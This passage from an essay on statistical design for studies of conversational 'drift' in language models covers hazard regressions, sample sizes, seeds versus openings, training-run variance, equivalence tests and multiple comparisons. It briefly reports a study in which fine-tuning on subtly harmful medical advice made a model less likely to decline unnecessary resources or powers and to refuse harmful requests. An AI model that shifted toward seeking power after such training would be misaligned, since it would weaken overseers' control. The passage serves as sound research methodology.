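No published study appears to have fitted a hazard regression to self-interactions that settle into attractor states. The two large regression studies concern changed answers and eaten marshmallows, which are single acts that the experimenter can recognise at once, whereas drift has to last and usually needs a judge to identify it. Their odds ratios and median times therefore don't apply to drift, but their data layout, treatment of censoring and checks for proportionality do.

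Suitable transcripts already exist. The Alignment Forum post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* describes 30-turn conversations that begin from five openings similar to Anthropic's, and it includes code for repeating them. In one example, an endless farewell ceremony starts near turn 19 and fills the last 12 or so turns. Ko and Geiping have debates on 20 subjects. A researcher would mainly need to apply a fixed rule to every message to get event turns from either set.

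The two participants in a self-interaction resemble the marshmallow agents who could see each other. If each instance has its own event turn, the regression can include a column for whether the other instance has already drifted. A positive coefficient could mean that one instance leads the other to drift, or that the same strange message, which both had just read, pushed both towards drift. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could replace one instance's drifted message with an ordinary one in randomly chosen conversations and check whether this delays the other's drift.

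A good first step would be to read 20 of Anthropic's 200 conversations with Mythos Preview, chosen at random, up to turn 20. This would almost certainly show whether the constant or the delayed hazard is closer to the truth, because 41% of conversations would be circling by then under the constant hazard and none under the delayed one.

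## How many conversations does a comparison of models or training methods need?

Twenty transcripts could be enough to answer the question about Mythos Preview's farewells, but most comparisons involve smaller differences and need many more conversations. The simplest calculations assume that conversations are independent, so they usually underestimate the number needed when several conversations share an opening.

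### What three runs can show, and what 200 can

Three runs per condition is a common design. Kong and colleagues used it for most of their experiments, and Ko and Geiping repeated selected self-interactions with three seeds. If all three runs converge, the exact 95% confidence interval for the share of conversations that converge runs from 29% to 100%. The lower limit is 29% because a model that converges in a share *p* of its conversations converges in all three runs with probability $p^3$, which is about 2.5% when *p* is 0.29. With ten runs, all converging, the lower limit would be 69%.

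The usual formula for such an interval fails here. It takes the observed share $\hat p$ among *n* conversations and calculates

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

With three out of three, the square root in the formula is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested this formula, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples, on simulated evaluations. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either Wilson's interval, which standard software includes, or a Bayesian one. For three out of three, Wilson's interval starts at 44%, and a Bayesian interval that treats all rates as equally likely beforehand starts at 40%. The exact interval starts at 29% because it guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true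 rate is. Three conversations are too few to settle much, since the choice of method alone moves the lower limit by 15 points.

With 200 conversations, the methods nearly agree. For the 32% of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations that ended in spiritual bliss, the usual formula gives 25.5 to 38.5% and Wilson's gives 25.9 to 38.8%. The usual formula fails again for the later models, which had no such endings in 200 conversations. The upper limit of about 1.5% given in the first section is the true rate that would produce no cases in 200 about 5% of the time. A two-sided interval, which allows 2.5% on each side, reaches 1.8%. The one-sided limit is roughly 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of conversations, so a developer who wants to show that an end state occurs in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations needs about 3,000 without any cases.

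Comparing two models takes more data than describing one. The power of a study is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size if that difference exists. Detecting a true difference as large as the one observed between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 in emoji endings (66% and 57%) takes about 455 conversations per model, for 80% power at the conventional 5% significance level.

### Counting events

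Comparing shares at the horizon ignores when the events happened. A comparison of hazards uses that information, and its precision depends mainly on the number of events, *D*. If each of the two models contributes about half of them, the standard error of the logarithm of the hazard ratio is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{D/2} + \frac{1}{D/2}} = \frac{2}{\sqrt{D}}$$

To have 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the true value must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero. Solving for *D* gives a formula that the statistician David Schoenfeld derived for clinical trials:

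$$D = \frac{4\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{(\ln \text{HR})^2}$$

where HR is the hazard ratio the study should be able to detect.

| Hazard ratio | Events for 80% power | Events for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66 | 88 |
| 1.5 | 191 | 256 |
| 1.25 | 631 | 845 |

These are totals for both models together. They are enough to detect a difference but not to measure it precisely. If a study with 66 events finds a hazard ratio of 2, the 95% interval runs from about 1.2 to 3.2. The formula assumes the hazard ratio is the same at every turn, and it may not be, for several reasons given in the previous section.

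The number of conversations needed depends on how often a conversation produces an event. In a constructed example, one model has a hazard of 0.05 per turn and the other 0.025. By turn 30, the event has occurred in $1 - 0.95^{30}$, or 79%, of the first model's conversations and 53% of the second's. One conversation from each model therefore produces 1.32 events on average, so the 66 events needed require about 51 conversations per model. If the conversations end at turn 15 instead, the shares fall to 54% and 32%, and 66 events require about 78 conversations per model.

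The shorter horizon doesn't save much if the experimenter stops each run at its event:

| Horizon | Conversations per model | Total turns, stopping at the event | Total turns, always running to the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 51 | about 1,890 | 3,060 |
| 15 | 78 | about 1,820 | 2,340 |

With a constant hazard, a conversation that has not yet drifted is as likely to drift at turn 28 as at turn 3. The study needs a fixed number of drift events, so it needs roughly the same total number of turns at risk whether it runs many short conversations or fewer long ones. The longer horizon requires slightly more turns because a larger share of them come from the model that drifts less often per turn.

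The shorter horizon saves more than the table shows. Later turns take more compute because the model has to process a longer transcript, and a rule that requires drift to last three turns adds two turns after every event. Stopping at the event also requires judging the conversation while it runs.

However, a study that stops at turn 15 can't detect anything that starts later. If Mythos Preview's farewells have the delayed hazard described earlier, which is zero for 20 turns, 78 conversations of 15 turns would contain no farewells. The two designs also require equal resources only if the hazard is constant, and a 15-turn study provides no data on the hazard after turn 15. A sensible compromise is to run every conversation for 15 turns and continue a random third of the unfinished ones to turn 30.

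Slow drift requires many conversations to study at either horizon. With hazards of 0.01 and 0.005, the hazard ratio is still 2, but a study of 30-turn conversations would need about 165 per model because most would end without drift.

### More openings or more seeds?

The 51 conversations per model are enough only if they are independent. Conversations from the same opening prompt tend to drift at similar times, so ten of them contain less information than ten from different openings. The design effect is the factor by which this increases the required number. With *m* conversations per opening and an intraclass correlation ρ, it is

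$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

If ρ is 0.2 and each opening has ten seeds, the design effect is 2.8, so the number of conversations needed rises from 51 to about 143. The table shows other ways to reach the same precision when each model has its own openings.

| Seeds per opening | Design effect | Conversations per model | Openings per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 51 | 51 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 62 | 31 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 92 | 19 |
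| 10 | 2.8 | 143 | 15 |
| 20 | 4.8 | 245 | 13 |

Going from 10 seeds to 20 reduces the number of openings needed by only two and adds about 100 conversations per model. With ten openings, no number of seeds would be enough, because even infinitely many seeds per opening would require at least 51 × 0.2 = 10.2 openings. More seeds average out the randomness of sampling, but they can't correct for a set of openings that happens to be unusually prone to drift.

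Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect on real evaluations. One of them, GSM-Symbolic, consists of school mathematics problems created by changing details in templates. When Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from 100 different templates, the model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points between draws. With 100 problems from only ten templates, it was 9.2 points. The intraclass correlation was about 0.74, so a tenth variant of a template added very little information. In SWE-bench Verified, where programming tasks come from 12 software projects, the typical correlation was only 0.034. Drawing 40 tasks from two projects instead of at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

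The contrast between 0.74 and 0.034 shows why it is risky to borrow a correlation from another study. It also raises the question of what counts as a separate opening. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, asks each of 30 questions in six wordings and treats the result as 30 independent units instead of 180. By the same logic, Anthropic's 200 self-interactions per model, which all began with phrasings of "You may act freely", are a good sample of what that instruction produces but close to a single opening as a sample of open-ended conversations in general.

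The number of openings matters less if the claim is only about the openings in the study. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently each time, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. If a company cares only about the 20 standard prompts in its own product, those prompts are not a sample from a larger set, so more seeds are the right way to gain precision.

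For a general claim, the best number of seeds depends on the cost of a new opening. If a new opening costs as much as *c* conversations, the most efficient number of seeds per opening is approximately

$$m = \sqrt{c \cdot \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

If ρ = 0.2 and writing and checking an opening costs as much as running four conversations, the most efficient number of seeds per opening is 4. If openings cost almost nothing, one seed per opening would be most efficient, although at least some openings need two so that the researcher can estimate ρ.

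Uncertainty is also hard to estimate with few openings. A common method is to resample whole groups of questions, which in a drift study means resampling openings with all their runs. On GSM-Symbolic with ten templates, Qiu found that 95% intervals from this method contained the true value 85% of the time, compared with 51% for intervals that ignored the templates. On SWE-bench, resampling projects gave 53% coverage when the tasks came from two projects and 0% when they came from one, because there was then nothing to resample. Estimating ρ from earlier data and widening the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect raised coverage to 93 to 98% on these designs.

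That correction worked for average success rates. It worked less well for the share of problems a model solves at least once in 16 attempts, where coverage fell to 76% with ten templates. A drift study would face a similar problem if it reported how many openings lead to bliss in at least one of 16 runs, so it is safer to report the share of all runs that reach it.

### Running both models on the same openings

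In the crossed design described earlier, both models start from the same openings. How much precision this recovers depends on the correlation *c* between an opening's effects on the two models. For a comparison of averages, the number of conversations has to be multiplied by

$$(1-\rho) + m\rho\,(1-c)$$

in place of the design effect. The two are equal when *c* is 0. With ρ = 0.2, the 51 conversations per model become:

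| Correlation between the models' opening effects | With 1 seed per opening | With 10 seeds per opening |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51 | 143 |
| 0.5 | 46 | 92 |
| 1 | 41 | 41 |

Pairing can therefore reduce the number of conversations needed from 143 to 41, but only if openings affect both models alike. In that case, adding seeds helps as much as adding openings. These figures are approximate for hazard ratios, and a simulation like the one described below can check them.

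In Wang's results for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models with about 50% accuracy would have to differ by 11 percentage points to be distinguishable without pairing. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers per problem reduces it to between 2 and 4. Across many evaluations, Wang found that prediction noise usually exceeds the data noise that remains after pairing, so collecting repeated answers is worthwhile.

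This may not hold for drift, though if it does, it seems to contradict the advice to prefer openings over seeds. Wang's models were answering questions with right and wrong answers, and similar models tend to fail on the same questions. It is unknown whether they also drift from the same openings. In Ko and Geiping's debates, the endpoints for different subjects became more alike over the turns for some models and less alike for others, so a correlation near 1 seems optimistic. Until someone has measured that correlation, many openings with two or three seeds each are the safer choice.

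*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature 0, each chance becomes either 0 or 1. The randomness within questions disappears, but the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and sampling more answers per question can't reduce it. In a drift study, a lower temperature could also change the event turns.

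The analysis has to match the study's design. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) recommends hierarchical Bayesian models, which represent questions, topics and language models as separate levels. Like the random effects in the previous section, these models pull extreme estimates towards the average. This helps when each opening has only two or three runs, and the framework is designed to work with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. But if a study has only three openings, the estimated variation between them will depend largely on the researcher's assumptions.

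*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, also uses models that estimate how much of the variance comes from each source. These estimates are the most useful result of a small first study for planning the next one, because they show whether to add openings, seeds or something else.

### Comparing training methods

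Training one model with each method and running many conversations can't show whether a new method reliably makes models drift later in a conversation. It measures only those two checkpoints (saved versions of a model's weights), though very precisely. Training is partly random, for instance in the order of the examples, so two runs of the same method can produce models that drift at different times.

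If the developer trains *G* models with each method and runs *n* independent conversations per model, the variance of the difference between the two average event turns is

$$2\left(\frac{\sigma_G^2}{G} + \frac{\sigma_c^2}{Gn}\right)$$

where $\sigma_G^2$ is the variance between training runs and $\sigma_c^2$ the variance between conversations with one model. In a constructed example, the standard deviations are 3 turns between training runs and 15 turns between conversations.

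| Training runs per method | Conversations per training run | Standard error of the difference (turns) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 250 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 100 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 50 | 1.6 |

Spreading 500 conversations over five training runs instead of one halves the standard error, but running ten times as many conversations with a single checkpoint barely reduces it.

An analysis that ignores training variation also understates the uncertainty. With one checkpoint per method and 500 conversations per checkpoint, the developer would calculate a standard error of 0.95 turns when the real one is 4.3. If the two methods were equally good on average, the developer would still find a statistically significant difference about two times out of three.

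The simplest sound analysis reduces each training run to one number, such as its restricted mean, and compares the methods with a *t*-test on those numbers. To be significant, the difference between two methods must exceed 2.3 estimated standard errors with five runs per method, 2.8 with three, and 4.3 with two.

Three runs per condition can be more informative in a larger experiment, because estimates of training variation can be pooled across conditions. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree* (2026), a study of how language models transfer grammatical structure between languages, trained 72 models, three for each of 24 combinations of conditions. Its regression has one random effect for each test item and another for each training run. If training variation is about the same in all 24 combinations, they provide 48 degrees of freedom for estimating it, while two methods with three runs each provide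 four.

Real training runs may vary less than those in the constructed example. Kaplan further trained (fine-tuned) two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and measured how this changed their behaviour on other questions. In that study, "drift" means a difference between versions of a model, not a change during a conversation. When all the advice was harmful, the share of answers in which Qwen3.5-9B declined unnecessary resources or powers fell by 12.1 percentage points in one training run and 12.4 in a second run with a different seed. When 75% of the advice was harmful, the falls were 1.2 and 2.3 points.

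This agreement is reassuring for an effect of 12 points, but two runs give a very poor estimate of how much results vary between runs. These were also short fine-tunes of an existing model. Results could vary more with longer training, or with reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own varied attempts.

Kaplan's baseline was the same model fine-tuned on an equal amount of correct advice, rather than the original model, because any fine-tuning can change behaviour. Fine-tuning on correct advice reduced refusals of harmful requests from 87% to 79%, although the test was too small to rule out chance. A study of anti-drift training needs a similar control to separate the method's effect from that of extra training in general. Kaplan also found that measurements of an unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between server instances, so it is better to run all conditions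 on the same server, in mixed order, than to finish one condition before starting the next.

A formula similar to the one for openings gives the most efficient number of conversations per training run. If a run costs as much as *c* conversations, that number is $\sqrt{c}\;\sigma_c/\sigma_G$. With the constructed values and a run that costs as much as 1,000 conversations, it is about 160. Beyond that number, the money is better spent on another training run.

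None of this applies to claims about named models. A company deciding which of two finished checkpoints to release needs to know how those two behave, and running more conversations is the right way to find out.

### Showing that a change made no difference

Developers often want to show that a change, such as a cheaper way of running a model, does not make the model drift sooner. A non-significant test is not enough to show this, because a small study will usually find no significant difference even if one exists. A study with 66 events that estimates a hazard ratio of exactly 1 has a 90% interval from 0.67 to 1.5, so the new version's hazard of drifting could still be almost 50% higher than the old version's.

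An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first sets a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The two versions count as equivalent only if the whole 90% interval lies inside the margin. (The interval is 90% because the claim involves two one-sided tests, one at each end, and each has a 5% error rate.) If the true hazard ratio is 1, 80% power requires

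$$D = \frac{4\,(1.645 + 1.282)^2}{(\ln M)^2}$$

events for a margin from 1/*M* to *M*. That is 209 events for a margin of 0.67 to 1.5 and 688 for a margin of 0.8 to 1.25.

Margins stated in turns are easier to discuss with people who know the product. In a constructed example with a hazard of 0.05 and a horizon of 30, showing that two restricted means differ by less than two turns takes about 460 conversations per model. The researcher has to choose the margin before seeing the data, because afterwards one can always find a margin that the results satisfy. Kaplan is more flexible and reports the smallest margin the data would support, so readers can judge whether it is small enough for them.

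Luettgau and colleagues suggest treating two results as equivalent when their intervals overlap completely. This criterion is weak because a study with little data can meet it simply by having wide intervals, which overlap easily. An equivalence margin avoids this problem.

A finding of equivalence also applies only to the conditions tested. When Qwen3.5-9B reasoned before answering, the version that Kaplan had trained on 75% harmful advice differed from the control by about one percentage point, with a 95% interval of roughly −3 to +1. With reasoning off, the same version differed from its control by 30 points. Similarly, finding that two models drift equally in short coding conversations doesn't show that they do so in emotional ones.

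### Many comparisons, and when to stop

Seven models can be paired in 21 ways. If the models don't differ and the researcher tests each pair at the 5% level, about one pair will appear to differ by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. With this correction for 21 tests, detecting a hazard ratio of 2 takes about 126 events per pair instead of 66.

Holm's method protects equally well and misses fewer real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/21, the next with 5%/20, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of findings that are false, which suits exploratory work. The software library *evalci* (2026) applies either method to every pair of models, so users can't correct for only the comparisons they decide to report.

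*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) analysed six models on 1,497 shared questions and found that claims about their order held up only after accounting for both pairing and multiple comparisons. Luettgau and colleagues argue that a single hierarchical model makes a separate correction unnecessary. That is reasonable if the hierarchical model also pulls the estimates for the different language models towards each other, which makes extreme differences less likely to appear by chance. Mandujano Reyes treats only the questions as random effects, so the estimates for the language models are not pulled together and the comparisons still need correcting.

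Kong and colleagues corrected for multiple testing within families of tests, each defined by an outcome, a type of intervention and a group of models. This controls errors within each family but not across all of them. Only reinforcement learning aimed at diversity significantly increased the differences between runs, and the transcripts showed that these runs had degenerated into different repetitive sequences, many of them nonsensical. Statistical correction can't detect this problem, so researchers need to read some of the transcripts behind every significant result.

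Trying several event rules also counts as making multiple comparisons, so the plan should name one main rule and treat the others as checks.

Testing repeatedly as the data come in causes a similar problem. Suppose a researcher tests for a difference after every batch and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05. With five equally spaced tests, the false positive rate rises from 5% to about 14%, and with ten, to about 19%. If early stopping would save a lot of money, the researcher can plan the tests in advance and use a stricter threshold, for example p < 0.016 at each of five tests.

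Researchers can also stop once the result is precise enough. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends collecting answers until Bayesian intervals reach a width chosen beforehand. If the interval came from the usual formula for a proportion instead, this rule could end a study after three conversations that all converged, because the interval would have zero width. For hazard ratios, the standard error depends mainly on the number of events, so stopping at a planned number of events gives approximately the planned precision. Conversations already in progress should continue to their event or the horizon, because discarding them would remove mostly slow ones.

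The same paper declares a difference only when two intervals don't overlap, which is stricter than testing the difference at the 5% level. For two independent estimates with equal standard errors, 95% intervals separate only when p is below about 0.006, so a study would need about two thirds more data to reach 80% power than it would with the 5% test. An interval for the difference itself requires less data and can account for pairing.

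### Simulating the study before running it

Formulas become unreliable when a design combines shared openings, several training runs, exits and a hazard that changes over the turns. Simulation can handle all of these. The researcher generates many datasets with known properties, analyses each one as planned, and counts how often the analysis detects the difference built into the data.

1. Collect pilot data from at least 15 openings, with two or more seeds for each model. Qiu recommends this minimum number of sources because smaller pilots were unreliable. With six source questions, predictions of how much concentration would increase the standard deviation were between 38% too low and 20% too high. Earlier studies can serve as a pilot if they used similar openings and published their event turns.
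2. Fit a turn-by-turn hazard regression to the pilot. It should estimate how the hazard changes over the conversation, how much openings vary, how differently they affect the two models, and how often the models leave or runs fail. Training variation needs pilot runs of its own, or an assumption.
3. Choose the smallest difference that would matter in practice. Don't use the difference found in the pilot, which is often too large if it was the reason for doing a bigger study. In Kaplan's preliminary run, harmful advice appeared to reduce aligned answers by about 18 points, but new questions gave 12. A study with 80% power for 18 points has only about 46% power for 12.
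4. Choose a design: the number of openings, seeds, training runs and turns.
5. Simulate one study. Draw random effects for the openings and training runs, then go through each conversation turn by turn, drawing an event or an exit with the estimated probabilities until something happens or the conversation reaches the horizon. If the judge makes mistakes, add them at the rates found in the pilot.
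6. Analyse the simulated data exactly as planned for the real data, including corrections for multiple comparisons, and record whether the difference is significant.
7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 at least 1,000 times. The share of significant results is the power, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points when the power is near 80%.
8. Repeat everything with no true difference. If much more than 5% of the results are significant, the analysis is wrong, most likely because it ignores some form of grouping.
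9. Try less favourable assumptions and other designs, and choose the cheapest design that still has enough power. With ten seeds per opening, an intraclass correlation of 0.4 instead of 0.2 would raise the 143 conversations in the earlier example to 235.

As a counterpart to step 8 with real data, the researcher can split one model's conversations at random within each opening and check that the hazard ratio between the two halves is close to 1. Kaplan did a similar check by collecting two independent sets of answers from every version of the models and comparing each version with itself. On one set of questions, the 95% intervals excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, about as many as expected by chance.

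### What to report

- The numbers of openings, seeds per opening and training runs, listed separately. "600 conversations" could mean 200 openings with three seeds or three openings with 200.
- The horizon, the number of events for each model, and the number of conversations that stopped early for each reason.
- The event rule, and whether the researchers fixed it before generating the conversations.
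- The estimated difference with its interval, and whether the interval treats conversations, openings or training runs as the independent units.
- The intraclass correlation and the variation between training runs, which other researchers need for planning.
- Every comparison made, including those with other event rules, and the method of correction.
- The planned and actual sample sizes, and the reason for stopping.
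- For a finding of no difference, the margin and when the researchers chose it.
- A file with one row per conversation, giving its model, training run, opening, seed, last observed turn and outcome.
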